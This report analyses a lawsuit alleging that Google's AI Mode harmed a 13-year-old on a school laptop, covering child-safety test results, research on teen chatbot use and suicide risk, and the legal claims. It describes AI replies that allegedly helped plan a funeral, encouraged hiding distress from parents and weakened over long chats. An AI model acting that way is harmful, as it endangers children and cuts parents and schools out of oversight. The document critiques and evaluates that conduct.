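AI Mode's friendliness could make this worse. It often ended a reply with a question or an offer to discuss something else. In a test of romantic attachment, not self-harm, it told a test account, "your secret is completely safe here!" That is a poor thing to tell any child who may be hiding something. In searches about drugs and alcohol, the two features suggested talking to a trusted adult in only 2 of 60 cases. KORA's results suggest this omission is important, because of three habits Herlin compared with overall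 safety scores, sending children to an adult was the best predictor, accounting for about 77% of the variation between models.

Google rejected the assessment, and a spokesperson called the queries "ambiguous and contrived" and unlike the way people use Search (McNeal, 2026, *Google fires back at report claiming Search's AI tools are unsafe*). That objection is reasonable for some of the indirect prompts, such as one about feeling like a burden, which could mean several things, but it is less convincing for the 214 serious ones. Emma's alleged messages were as plain as many of those, and thousands of messages a month is not typical use of a search engine either.

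### Plain statements, hints and long chats

Chatbots now handle a direct statement about suicide fairly well. Koetsier reports in *Gemini 3 Just Scored 100% On A Critical Test* that Gemini 3 was the first major model to get a perfect score on the CARE test, which measures how models respond to self-harm and mental health crises. The test comes from Sean Dadashi, a co-founder of the company Rosebud. The article doesn't specify Gemini 3 Flash, so the score may belong to a larger model in the same family.

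Mpathic, a Seattle company, worked with clinicians to test six leading models. The models mostly avoided dangerous answers to prompts about suicide but did worse when the warning signs were subtle or emerged over a long conversation, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. These chatbots had improved on explicit talk of suicide, but the testers still judged them unsafe for teenagers across the full range of mental health conditions.

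Emma allegedly told AI Mode outright that she was planning her own funeral, but a request for songs is a hint at most. If the allegations are accurate, AI Mode either missed a statement that chatbots usually detect or responded to it properly at first and then failed to take it into account.

There is better reason to suspect the second. The January assessment of the Gemini app found that its safeguards could weaken over long conversations. Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, tested how models answer children aged 7 to 11 and found that their answers can become less safe after repeated follow-up questions. Their study covered younger children and did not look at suicidal users, but the same weakness could affect a 13-year-old.

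A longer conversation can also make a model's response safer if the model uses the earlier messages to judge the new one. Common Sense Media's researchers searched for extreme weight-loss tips and then asked about a red mark on a knuckle. AI Overviews suggested ordinary skin conditions, but AI Mode connected the mark with the earlier searches, identified it as a sign of an eating disorder and urged emergency care.

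Most benchmarks cannot measure risks that develop gradually over a conversation. *CAREBench* (2026), which tests child safety with a single message at a time, acknowledges that it leaves them out, though it found that models had persistent trouble with scenarios about relationships and dependency. KORA's test conversations last three turns, which is only slightly better. By March, Emma was allegedly exchanging at least 65 messages a day, more than in ten KORA tests combined. KORA has since added a tool that extends its conversations and mentions comparing three turns with eight, but eight turns is still short.

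Experts also disagree about what a chatbot should do once it recognizes a crisis. Sentio's *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?* uses a five-part standard drawn up by four clinicians: a good reply names the risk, shows concern, encourages the user to seek help, gives a specific resource and invites the user to keep talking. Common Sense Media would rather Google's search features made the user stop after certain harmful searches. Inviting the user to continue avoids a flat refusal, but it also keeps a child talking to a chatbot whose next reply may be worse. For a 13-year-old alone at night, the better compromise is to keep responding until she has reached someone, and to refuse any other topic in the meantime.

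### Google's own documents

AI companies usually publish a new model with a model card, which describes its intended uses, limits and test results. Google DeepMind's card for a later model, *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, also gives Gemini 3 Flash's scores on reasoning and long texts. One test relevant to long chats places eight similar requests in a conversation roughly as long as a novel and checks whether the model can find the right one. Gemini 3 Flash scored 67%, and the newer model scored 77%.

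A model needs that sort of memory to connect a request for songs with a funeral a child mentioned hours earlier. But the test measures only whether the model can find the earlier message, and a model could find it and still suggest the songs.

A safety score for the model would not be enough to judge AI Mode, which Google built around the model. Common Sense Media reports that Google publishes no safety or performance data by age for AI Mode or AI Overviews. Google's internal results could be much more informative than KORA's. If Google compared Gemini 3 Flash with the previous model on self-harm before the release, the results would show whether the newer model was worse and whether Google had evidence of that at the time.

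### How AI Mode differs from the model

KORA's benchmark sends a message to a model and grades the reply. When a student types into AI Mode, Google adds its own instructions, retrieves web pages for the model to use, and may apply filters or show a crisis panel. Any of these can make the answer better or worse.

The 26-point average gain in Herlin's results suggests that instructions can make a large difference. KORA describes an app maker, Pebble, that rewrote its instructions after a poor result and ran the benchmark again. If Google told the model that a student was under 18, AI Mode may have done better than KORA's basic test would predict. But the gain for psychological safety was only 14 points. If the 7% comes from the basic test, the same gain would bring Gemini 3 Flash to 21%, which is still poor.

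When a tester told AI Mode that they felt like a burden to their family, it returned a list of links instead of generating an answer. Two of the links led to forums where users discussed suicidal thoughts. A test of the model alone would have missed this danger because it came from the search results.

Each test differs from Emma's case in a different way.

| Test | What it tested | How it differs from Emma's case |
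|---|---|---|
| KORA's benchmark | Models without a product around them | None of AI Mode's instructions, web results or filters, and only three messages from the child |
| Common Sense Media, January 2026 | The Gemini app for schools | A product her school had blocked |
| Common Sense Media, July 2026 | AI Mode and AI Overviews | Family accounts, two to four months after her chats ended |

KORA has also tested finished products, in *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most*. A simulated child used 11 apps through their ordinary screens, with the default settings and safeguards in place. The judge gave failing grades to 47% of the 1,144 conversations. Apps built for schools did better than companions and general assistants. The method allows for only four conversations per risk in each app, which is too few for a reliable score on mental health alone, and KORA acknowledges that short chats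 miss what happens over weeks of use. But the same approach would work for testing AI Mode on a school account.

### A test that would fit the case

A better test would recreate the AI Mode that Emma used. It would run on a school account labeled under 18, with her school's settings and the model, instructions and filters Google was using on the date of each chat. Outsiders can no longer run such a test because Google has since changed the product. Google may have kept the old versions, and the family's lawyers could ask for them in discovery.

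The testers would then need Emma's own messages. A model can answer the same message differently each time, so for each important message they could give the system the conversation up to that point and generate 100 replies. If 60 of them helped with the funeral, the failure would be typical of the product. If only one did, the failure would be rare, although a product that exchanges thousands of messages with a child has many chances to fail.

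The testers should repeat the exercise with the previous Gemini model. Much safer replies from that model would support the claim that Google's rushed release made Gemini's replies less safe, while identical results would undercut it. Running the same messages through the Gemini app for schools would show whether Google already had safeguards that would have stopped the conversation. To measure the effect of conversation length, the testers could send the same message at the start of a new chat and again after 10, 100 and 500 others.

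Child psychologists should grade the replies without knowing which system wrote them, using criteria agreed on before the test. A judge could keep the messages sealed and have an independent expert run the test, so Emma's private writing would not have to become public.

Even this test could only be run one reply at a time, because the log doesn't show how Emma would have responded to a different reply. If the older model had told her to wake her father, she might have done it, or she might have typed something else.

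## Surveys, usage data and case reports on cause

A test showing that AI Mode's replies were dangerous would not show that they made Emma suicidal. General cause is whether using a chatbot as she allegedly did can make a young person suicidal, and specific cause is whether it did so in her case. The same distinction arises in lawsuits over medicines, where a drug may be able to damage the liver but a particular patient's liver may have failed for another reason.

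Research gives some support to general cause but has not established it. Specific cause depends on Emma's own records, which no survey can replace.

### How many teenagers confide in chatbots

*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025, just before Emma's heavy use allegedly began. In the survey, 19.2% said they had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% in a similar survey a year earlier. This was less common among younger children, with 23 of the 229 respondents aged 12 to 14 in the main analysis, or 10% before weighting, saying they had done it.

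Only 5.8% of those who had asked for such advice did so daily or almost daily, which is about 1% of all respondents. If the family's account is right, Emma asked for it that often.

Most of the young people who had asked for advice (63.3%) had told no one about it. This suggests that many teenagers keep such chats private without any coaching, whereas Emma's lawyers say Gemini coached her to hide her distress. Still, hiding self-harm from a parent goes much further than not mentioning a chatbot.

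Other surveys give different totals. The table compares McBain's result with Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), a Rithm Project survey cited in Hopelab's *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026), and a Common Sense Media survey. Pew's sample size comes from Courthouse News.

| Survey | Respondents | Use of chatbots | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McBain and colleagues | 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 | Advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% |
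| Pew Research Center | 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 | Emotional support or advice | 12% |
| Pew Research Center | The same teenagers | Casual conversation | 16% |
| Rithm Project, in Hopelab | American teenagers | Personal and relational support | 18% |
| Common Sense Media | Teenagers | Use as "companions" | 72% |

Much of the variation probably comes from the wording. In *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted 620,699 ChatGPT conversations using a narrow and a broad definition. They found that 0.21% involved a real person explicitly seeking help with a psychological problem, while 4.90%, or 23 times as many, touched on mental health at all.

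### Company figures on suicidal users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week (1,500 per million) have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

OpenAI warns that these conversations are hard to detect and that its estimates include some false alarms and may change a great deal. The figures do not separate teenagers from adults. They also do not establish cause, because people who were already suicidal use ChatGPT too.

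A later OpenAI report gives a rough idea of how unusual Emma's use was. Teenagers spent less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and fewer than 2% used it continuously for more than three hours, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news story based on Reuters. Emma was allegedly exchanging at least 65 messages a day by March. If each message and its reply took a minute, she would have spent over an hour a day, or about half an hour if the lawyers' count includes the replies. Both estimates are well above the ChatGPT average.

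### Studies of what heavy use does

*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research that links AI use to depression, anxiety and suicidality in adolescents. Most of the studies surveyed people only once, so they cannot show whether the AI use or the mental health problems came first. It concluded that the evidence "does not point to direct causation" for suicidal thoughts or behavior.

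One study in the review followed Chinese adolescents over time. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health afterward. The distressed teenagers turned to AI to escape their feelings and to find company. This is the best evidence for Google's side on general cause, but a study of averages can easily miss a severe harm that affects one user in a thousand, and it cannot show what happens when a chatbot gives a suicidal child dangerous replies.

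*AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) found no research that had followed young chatbot users to see whether their risk of suicide changed. Such a study would address the question of cause directly. The reviewers work at Crisis Text Line, which offers crisis counseling by text message.

Experiments separate cause from effect better than surveys do, but the available ones measured loneliness or social health instead of suicidality. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) compared a group that stopped using AI for the study with a control group. Loneliness fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but participants' usual daily hours on AI made no difference to the effect. This fits the family's case poorly, since Emma's use was allegedly intense but lasted only a few months.

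Other results conflict. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a controlled study in which a companion chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. Four weeks after the study ended, word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot. But *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which people who spent more time with a chatbot each day were lonelier and more dependent on it. The paper also warns that findings about adults may not apply to teenagers.

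In *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, a survey of 20,847 people, daily AI users reported more symptoms of depression. The link was generally modest, and the researchers could not tell whether AI use was the cause.

Nagata and colleagues cite a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves and 13.0% said one had encouraged suicidal thoughts. Younger adolescents reported this more often. Those shares are surprisingly high, given that only 12% of teenagers in Pew's survey had ever used a chatbot for emotional support. Some respondents may have been describing role play or a clumsy answer, and the researchers would need to see the conversations to know.

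### Case reports and a possible mechanism

Clinicians have described patients who got worse during long periods of chatbot use. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* reports that a minority of users seem to develop delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. Compulsive use, poor sleep and withdrawal from other people may come first. This pattern resembles the family's account of Emma's winter, including the late-night sessions.

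Case reports can show that something is possible, but they have no comparison group. Clinicians see the patients who became ill, not the heavy users who stayed well. Collections of case reports also vary in quality. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* lists a survey of 1,004 Chinese university students as one of its cases and a theoretical article as another. It acknowledges that the survey could not show whether chatbot use or depression came first.

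Nagata and colleagues describe four roles that AI can play in psychosis, a loss of contact with reality. It can trigger new symptoms, amplify existing ones, help develop a harmful story, or become the subject of a delusion. Nobody alleges that Emma was psychotic, but the first three roles help separate her lawyers' claims that Gemini set off her illness, made it worse and helped write the funeral plan. Gemini could have helped write the plan even if it did not set off her illness.

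According to one established theory, people begin to want to die when they feel they do not belong and are a burden to others. They become more likely to act when repeated exposure wears down their resistance to harming themselves. Researchers have proposed that a chatbot could contribute by taking the place of friends, discouraging a child from asking for help, and making suicide seem normal. Emma's alleged chats fit this theory well, but researchers have not yet tested it on chatbot users.

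### How distress can come first

Reverse causation means that the supposed effect is really the cause. In this case, teenagers would be turning to chatbots because they were already depressed.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 teenagers are depressed, and that half of them start using a chatbot heavily because they want someone to talk to. Only 10% of the other 900 do the same. There are now 140 heavy users, of whom 50, or 36%, are depressed. Among the 860 others, 50 are depressed, or 6%. A survey would find depression six times as common among heavy users, even though the chatbot had harmed nobody. (These numbers are invented.)

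A third factor can create the same pattern, a problem researchers call confounding. A teenager who falls out with her friends may become depressed and also have more time for a chatbot. In *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence*, adolescents who had suffered emotional abuse were more anxious and more dependent on AI. This finding is a general example with no bearing on Emma's family, which her lawyers describe as close and supportive.

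*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cites research in which lonely people sought out AI companions and continued use deepened their isolation. If something similar happened to Emma, evidence that she was unhappy before she started using AI Mode would not clear Google, because the replies could still have turned ordinary unhappiness into a crisis.

### Emma's timeline and the base rate

The family relies on three facts to connect Gemini with Emma's illness: she had no history of mental illness, the crisis began in the same month as her heavy use, and it grew worse as she chatted more.

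The lack of a history is weaker evidence than it sounds. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* reports that 18% of Americans aged 12 to 17 had a major depressive episode in the past year, and that 40% of them received no mental health care. Many depressed teenagers therefore have no record of their depression. Emma was also near the age at which mental illness most often begins, which Nagata and colleagues put at 14.5 years. That figure covers all mental disorders, so it is only a rough guide to depression.

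Even if all the episodes behind the 18% figure were new and spread evenly across the year, only about 1.5% of teenagers would become depressed in any one month. A child picked at random would therefore be unlikely to become depressed in the same month she began using a chatbot heavily. But Emma was not picked at random, as her case became a lawsuit because she fell ill. If 100,000 students had started using AI Mode heavily that December, up to 1,500 of them might have become depressed that month anyway.

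The main alternative to the family's account is that Emma became unhappy in early December and turned to AI Mode for comfort, rather than that the timing was a coincidence. Her heavy use and her illness would then also have started in the same month, but the order of events within that month might distinguish the two accounts.

The escalation has the same problem. In medicine, a harm that grows with the dose is a sign of cause, but a child may also chat more because she feels worse. Knowing whether the long sessions came before or after her worst days would be more informative.

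These base rates cover only depression, and the family alleges much more. Most teenagers with depression do not write their own eulogy or choose songs for their funeral. The chat logs could show Gemini's part in that planning, and in the alleged secrecy, without any population study. It will be much harder to prove that Gemini caused the underlying illness.

### Young users who report benefit

McBain and colleagues report that 91.7% of the young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice called it helpful. Most of these chose "somewhat helpful", and 25.0% of all who had asked chose "very helpful". Zuromski and colleagues cite a study of adult students who used an AI companion, in which 3% said it had stopped them from attempting suicide. There is no comparable figure for children.

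These are the users' own judgments. McBain and colleagues note that people may like a chatbot because it flatters them. A child who feels better after a chat may also put off telling an adult. Zuromski and colleagues describe interviews with adults who had used chatbots in a crisis. None reported using a crisis line, although the chatbots had referred them to one.

Emma's parents acted on the same evening they learned of the danger. If a reply in January had persuaded her to tell them, she would probably have had help two months earlier. Google could reasonably argue that a chatbot is better than nothing for a teenager with nobody to talk to, but that argument is weaker in Emma's case because her parents were ready to help.

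### Records that could settle specific cause

Records made for reasons unrelated to the lawsuit would be the most useful. American pediatricians commonly screen for depression from about age 12, so there may be a questionnaire from one of Emma's 2025 checkups. The notes from her emergency evaluation in March should record what she told clinicians about when her low mood began and what triggered it. Her school attendance records, messages to friends and searches from the autumn could show whether she was already struggling.

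Login times from the Chromebook would help show whether lack of sleep was another cause. If Emma was chatting until two in the morning in December and her mood fell afterward, the product could have contributed through lost sleep, even if its replies were harmless. But if she was already awake that late in November, her sleeplessness may have been an early symptom.

An independent psychiatrist could then interview Emma and her parents, list the plausible causes and check each against the records. The list would include a family history of depression, physical illness, trouble with friends and other things she saw online. Both sides will probably hire experts to do this, since the family must prove causation to win damages.

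The experts could also compare Emma's chats with her condition day by day. Zuromski and colleagues propose a similar study, in which high-risk adolescents would answer short mood surveys several times a day while researchers collected their chatbot transcripts. Emma filled in no such surveys, so the experts would have to judge her mood from her messages, schoolwork and sleep. The chats would be a biased source, because she may have opened AI Mode mostly when she felt bad.

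The family's strongest evidence would be ordinary messages in early December, then a reply that first raised the idea of a serious disorder, then Emma's growing belief that she had one. If she had written about wanting to die before any reply raised the subject, Google would have a good argument that her illness came first. The family would then have to show that the replies made her illness worse.

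## The product liability, negligence and concealment claims

Emma's family must prove both that Gemini's replies harmed her and that Google is legally responsible. Bot Mutiny lists eight causes of action, or legal grounds for seeking a remedy. Seven come from the general law on injuries and fraud, and the eighth from California's Companion Chatbot Law. The claims overlap, but they differ in what the family has to prove about Google's conduct and knowledge. The table summarizes California law on these claims.

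| Claim | Must Google have been at fault? | What must Google have known? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for design defect | No | Nothing |
| Strict liability for failure to warn | No | Nothing, if the best science of the time could have revealed the risk |
| Negligent design | Yes, by carelessness | What a careful company would have known |
| Negligent failure to warn | Yes, by carelessness | What a careful company would have known |
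| General negligence | Yes, by carelessness | That someone could foreseeably be hurt |
| Fraudulent concealment | Yes, by intent to deceive | The fact it hid |
| Negligent infliction of emotional distress | Yes, by carelessness | That serious distress was foreseeable |
| Companion Chatbot Law | Yes, by breaching a duty in the statute | Depends on the duty |

For each of the first seven claims, the family must prove that Google's product or conduct was a "substantial factor" in Emma's harm. In California, a substantial factor must be more than trivial, but it does not have to be the only cause. Google could therefore be liable for making Emma worse even if she was already unhappy in early December.

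### Strict liability for the design

A company can be strictly liable for a defective product even if it was careful. The family must show that Google supplied AI Mode, that its design was defective, and that the defect harmed Emma while she was using the product in a reasonably foreseeable way. Foreseeable use should be easy to show, since Google could expect a 13-year-old to type her worries into a chat box.

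It is less certain that AI Mode counts as a product. Courts developed strict liability for physical goods such as bottles and power tools. In the Gavalas case, Google has already argued that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" are not suited to product liability claims, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). Emma's lawyers will probably respond that they are suing over the system that generated the replies, not any one sentence.

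Judges have drawn a similar line in lawsuits over social media. In *Bogard v. TikTok*, parents argued that YouTube's and TikTok's tools for reporting harmful videos were defective because videos they reported stayed up. Magistrate Judge Virginia DeMarchi dismissed the product claims in February 2025, according to the law firm Dechert. The parents added new allegations and lost again. The judge found that the alleged defect was not "content-agnostic", as quoted in MediaPost's *Google, TikTok Prevail In Battle Over Potentially Harmful Videos*. The parents were objecting to which videos the companies left up. But JURIST's *California federal judge rejects social media platforms’ effort to dismiss lawsuit* (2023) describes a ruling that let families pursue claims about addictive design.

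If the judge in Emma's case follows *Bogard*, some allegations will fit product law much better than others. The lack of an off switch or alerts and the missing chat histories would be flaws whatever Gemini wrote. The most disturbing allegations, the eulogy advice and the coaching in secrecy, are about Gemini's words, so they may be the hardest to bring as product claims. The family can answer that the videos in *Bogard* came from other users, whereas Google's own model wrote the replies to Emma.

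### What a consumer would expect

California has two tests for a defective design, and a plaintiff can win on either one. The state's Supreme Court set them out in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a case about a construction worker injured on a loader.

Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product was not as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. Jurors can judge those expectations from their own experience, without expert testimony. The family argues that parents expect a search engine on a school laptop to find web pages, and that nobody expects it to help a seventh grader hide self-harm from her family.

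The test works less well for the other allegations. People have looked up symptoms online for decades and know the results can be alarming, so a reply that led Emma to think she was depressed might not surprise an ordinary parent. A child may have different expectations. Common Sense Media warns that AI answers in Google Search often fail in ways young users may not notice.

Google will probably argue that the consumer expectations test does not apply. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), a case about how a car's wheel and floor behaved in a crash, the California Supreme Court limited the test to products whose users know from everyday experience how safe they should be. AI Mode was nine months old in December 2025, and few people know how reliably a chatbot can detect a crisis over thousands of messages. The judge might therefore allow the test for the secrecy allegation and require expert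 evidence for the rest.

### Risk against benefit, and the safer designs

The second test compares a design's risks with its benefits. It helps the family because, once they show that the design caused Emma's injury, Google must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. The jury considers how serious and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what that design's cost and drawbacks would have been.

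The published accounts do not set out a list of safer designs, but the allegations imply several.

| Safer design | Allegation or remark behind it | Could it have protected Emma? | Google's likely objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A switch for the AI in Search | Schools could not turn AI Mode off | Probably, as her school had blocked two other chatbots | Search and AI are "deeply integrated" |
| AI off until an adult approves it | Google turned on some features by default without parents' permission | Yes, if the adult refused | Schools already control students' accounts |
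| Alerts to the school or parents | Google's products never issued one | Yes, if someone had read it | False alarms and loss of privacy |
| Chat histories that adults can read | Google withholds them on student accounts | Only if an adult had looked | Privacy |
| A later release or the older model | Google rushed out Gemini 3 Flash | Only if the older model's replies were safer | The new model is better in other ways |
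| A firm stop after a crisis message | Emma could return "over and over" | Possibly | A refusal may leave a child with no one to talk to |

The switch is the family's best example. It would have cost Google little, and the company already had one for the Gemini app. Parents can also turn the Gemini app on or off for a child's supervised account, according to eWeek's *Google Disputes Child-Safety Report on AI Search as Control Gap Persists*. Neither the school controls nor the parental controls had a similar switch for AI answers in Search. Schools that wanted AI Mode could still have used it, so Google could not easily argue that a switch would deprive students of its benefits.

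Google could make a better argument about the likelihood of harm. One injured child among perhaps millions of users could mean that the risk was tiny, or that other families never found out what their children had been typing. Google's records of how often students mentioned suicide in AI Mode, and what replies they got, would show which is closer to the truth.

The family will want to tell the jury that Google later announced a plan to turn off Search for students by default. Federal courts generally do not allow evidence of a later safety measure to prove that the earlier design was defective, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make their products safer. An exception applies if the defendant disputes that a safer design was feasible. If Google tells the jury that it could not separate AI from Search, as an executive told The New York Times in the story on Slashdot, the court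 may admit the plan as evidence. The plan would show that Google could keep students out of Search until a school agreed, but not that it could offer Search without AI. Los Angeles's block is better evidence of that, and the rule does not exclude it because the school district, not Google, made the change.

### Failure to warn

The two warning claims are similar. For strict liability, the family must show that AI Mode posed a risk that was known or knowable at the time, that ordinary users would not have recognized it, that Google gave no adequate warning, and that the lack of warning contributed to Emma's harm. For negligence, they must show that a reasonably careful company would have known of the danger and warned people.

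The family alleges that Google did not tell parents about the potential risks of AI on Chromebooks, and that Emma's parents did not know she could use it. To give a useful warning, Google would have needed to say that students could hold open-ended conversations in Google Search, that the safeguards might fail, and that turning off the Gemini app would not turn off the Search feature.

Google could reply that the danger was well known, since newspapers had reported on teenagers' suicides after chatbot use and Emma's school had blocked two chatbots. The blocking would show that the school understood the general risk, but it would also suggest that the school did not know AI Mode was on the laptops, a fact that a warning should have disclosed.

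### The school or the parents

Google's customer was the school, which chose the laptops and managed the accounts, so Google may argue that it only had to warn the school. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), a case about an asbestos supplier, the California Supreme Court held that a supplier can sometimes rely on its customer to warn the people who end up exposed. The supplier must have warned the customer or sold to one that already knew of the danger, and it must have been reasonable to rely on the customer.

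That defense would be hard for Google to use if it never gave the school an adequate warning to pass on. Google announced AI Mode's arrival in Workspace accounts as a new feature rather than as a warning, and its page on age settings did not mention AI Mode.

Google made a related argument in *Schwarz v. Google*, a proposed class action that accuses it of secretly collecting data on schoolchildren. Judge Richard Seeborg is hearing the case in federal court in California, according to Law360's *Schwarz et al v. Google LLC* (2025). In July 2025, Google asked Seeborg to dismiss the case, arguing that it did not need parents' consent because it had the schools' consent, according to MLex's *Google moves to dismiss edtech privacy suit for collecting K-12 students' data* (2025). The parents replied that this "radical position finds no support in the law", as quoted in MLex's *Google can't rely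 on schools to get consent to collect student data* (2025).

Both sides can cite earlier rulings. In New Mexico's lawsuit against Google over student data, a federal judge ruled in 2020 that direct notice to parents "might be preferred in a perfect world" but that the law required only a reasonable effort, according to Claims Journal's *US Judge Dismisses New Mexico Privacy Claims Against Google* (2020). The court accepted that schools could act as "intermediaries" between a company and parents, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

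In November 2024, Judge Rita Lin took a narrower view of schools' power in *Shanahan v. IXL Learning, Inc*. IXL, an education company, wanted to send parents to private arbitration because their schools had accepted its terms. Lin refused, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ed Tech Data Harvesting Lawsuit Can Move Forward, Judge Says* (2024). She rejected the idea that school districts act as parents' agents when they sign contracts with such companies. She also found that IXL had not shown that children's continued use of its tools was voluntary, since the tools were allegedly a mandatory part of the curriculum. Emma's parents make a similar point about the laptop.

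These cases are only a rough guide because they concern consent to data collection or arbitration, which a school can give without knowing that a product might endanger a child. The federal privacy law at issue in most of them also covers only children under 13, so it would not have applied to Emma once she turned 13.

The weakest part of both warning claims is whether a warning would have changed what happened. Parents might not have read a notice about another school app. The argument that a clear notice to the school would have helped is more likely to persuade a jury, because the school had already acted against the chatbots it knew about. But with no off switch, its staff would still have needed a web filter or a browser extension to act on the notice.

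### Negligence in the design and the rollout

For negligent design, the jury would decide whether Google took as much care as a reasonably careful company would have, given how likely and how serious the harm was. The evidence would be much the same as under the risk-benefit test, but the family would have to prove that Google was careless, rather than Google having to justify its design.

The claims rest mainly on the alleged early release of Gemini 3 Flash, its low scores on KORA, and Google's decision to put AI into a service that students could hardly avoid. They are weakest on what Google knew in December. KORA's results came too late for Google to have learned of the risks from them, and Google's own tests might have been reassuring.

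Since AI Mode is an online service that Google can update at any time, the family can argue that its duty of care continued after the release. Google learned more that winter. On January 9, Common Sense Media reported that the Gemini app for schools treated a sixth grader the same as a high school senior. The report covered a different product, but it might have led a careful company to check AI Mode. According to The New Indian Express, Google and Character.AI also agreed that month to settle several lawsuits by families of teenagers. *Google Sued Over Gemini AI Chatbot’s Alleged Role in Man’s Suicide* (Agraz, 2026) reports that the Gavalas lawsuit followed on March 4. That would have left Google little time to change anything before Emma's parents intervened 13 days later.

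The general negligence claim covers conduct that the design and warning claims may not cover. Law360 describes the central accusation as a careless rollout of a dangerous version of Gemini on school laptops. The family must prove that Google owed Emma a duty of care, failed to meet it, and harmed her as a result. They could still pursue this claim if the judge decides that AI Mode is a service and not a product.

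Duty is the weakest element of the negligence claim, at least for the missing alerts. American law usually requires people to avoid causing harm, but not to rescue someone from a danger they did not create unless they have a special relationship with that person. A school has such a relationship with its students. Google could argue that it supplies software to schools and never agreed to watch over the children. The family would have to show that Google helped create the danger through Gemini's replies. The missing alerts would then be part of the harm Google caused, not a failure to rescue.

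### Emotional distress

In California, negligent infliction of emotional distress is a form of negligence, so the family must prove duty, carelessness and causation. The distress must also be serious, meaning more than an ordinary person could be expected to cope with. The alleged months of despair and the emergency psychiatric evaluation would easily meet that standard if proven. For Emma, the claim adds little to the other negligence claims and has the same weaknesses.

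It could add more for her parents. A close relative who was present when someone was injured, and knew it was happening, can recover damages for the shock of witnessing it. Emma's mother was away from home on March 17 and watched on a screen as her daughter wrote the note. In *Ko v. Maxim Healthcare Services* (2020), a California appeals court allowed a claim by parents who had watched on a live video feed as a nurse allegedly abused their son. Emma's mother also watched in real time, but she saw words appearing in a document rather than an assault.

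The EdTech Law Center writes that "Emma brings claims", which suggests that the parents are suing only on her behalf. If they added their own claims, it would be hard to identify the injury they witnessed, because the father stopped Emma before she attempted suicide and the alleged harm from Gemini had built up over months while nobody was watching.

### Concealment and what Google's leaders knew

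Fraudulent concealment is the most serious accusation of the seven. The family must prove that Google hid an important fact it had a duty to disclose, that it meant to deceive them, that they did not know the fact and would have acted differently if they had, and that they suffered harm as a result.

The family alleges that Google concealed that Gemini was dangerous for children. They say that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and its co-founder Sergey Brin ordered the company to build Gemini into its products. They also allege that both men knew the new model was dangerous and that Google released it months ahead of schedule to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither man is a defendant. Google has not publicly responded to this allegation in detail.

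The public accounts contain little evidence that either executive knew Gemini was unsafe for a 13-year-old. The lawyers' press release and Bot Mutiny's summary give a motive, a release date and KORA's scores, but they do not mention an internal email, a test result or a witness that would show such knowledge. An order to put Gemini into every product would show that the executives were ambitious, and a hurried release might show that they were careless, but neither would show that they knew of the danger. Any stronger evidence will probably have to come from discovery.

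In federal court, the family must first plead fraud in detail, including what Google concealed and from whom, though they can allege knowledge in general terms. That helps with the allegation about Pichai and Brin, but the complaint must still be specific about what Google should have disclosed and when.

The duty to disclose is another problem, because a California company generally owes it only to someone with whom it has some relationship or transaction. In *Bigler-Engler v. Breg* (2017), a teenager was injured by a cold therapy device she had obtained through her doctor. The appeals court threw out a concealment verdict against the manufacturer because the company had not dealt with her. Google could say that it dealt with Emma's school, but unlike that manufacturer, it supplied its service directly to Emma every day, through an account in her name. Her parents had no such connection.

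The family may have a stronger claim based on a half-truth, because a company that chooses to speak must not leave out facts that make its words misleading. Google gave schools a switch for the "Gemini app" while Gemini was also running inside Search, so a school that used the switch could easily conclude that it had turned Gemini off. Google would answer that the label was accurate and that it had publicly announced AI Mode. The missing chat histories could also support a claim of active concealment, unless they were missing because of a setting the school had chosen.

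### North Carolina or California law

Emma lives in North Carolina and used AI Mode there, and Google has its headquarters in California. If North Carolina law applies, two of the claims could fail, because the state has abolished strict liability in product cases. The statute, N.C. Gen. Stat. 99B-1.1, is a single sentence with no exception for children or software.

| Issue | California | North Carolina |
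|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for products | Available | Not available |
| Proof of a bad design | Google must justify the design once the family proves it caused harm | The family must prove that Google acted unreasonably |
| Carelessness by the injured person | Reduces the award | Normally bars any award |
| Punitive damages | No fixed cap | Capped at $250,000 or three times the other damages, whichever is higher |

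North Carolina's harsh rule on carelessness might not apply fully to Emma, because the state's courts presume that a child aged 7 to 13 cannot be negligent. A defendant can try to show otherwise.

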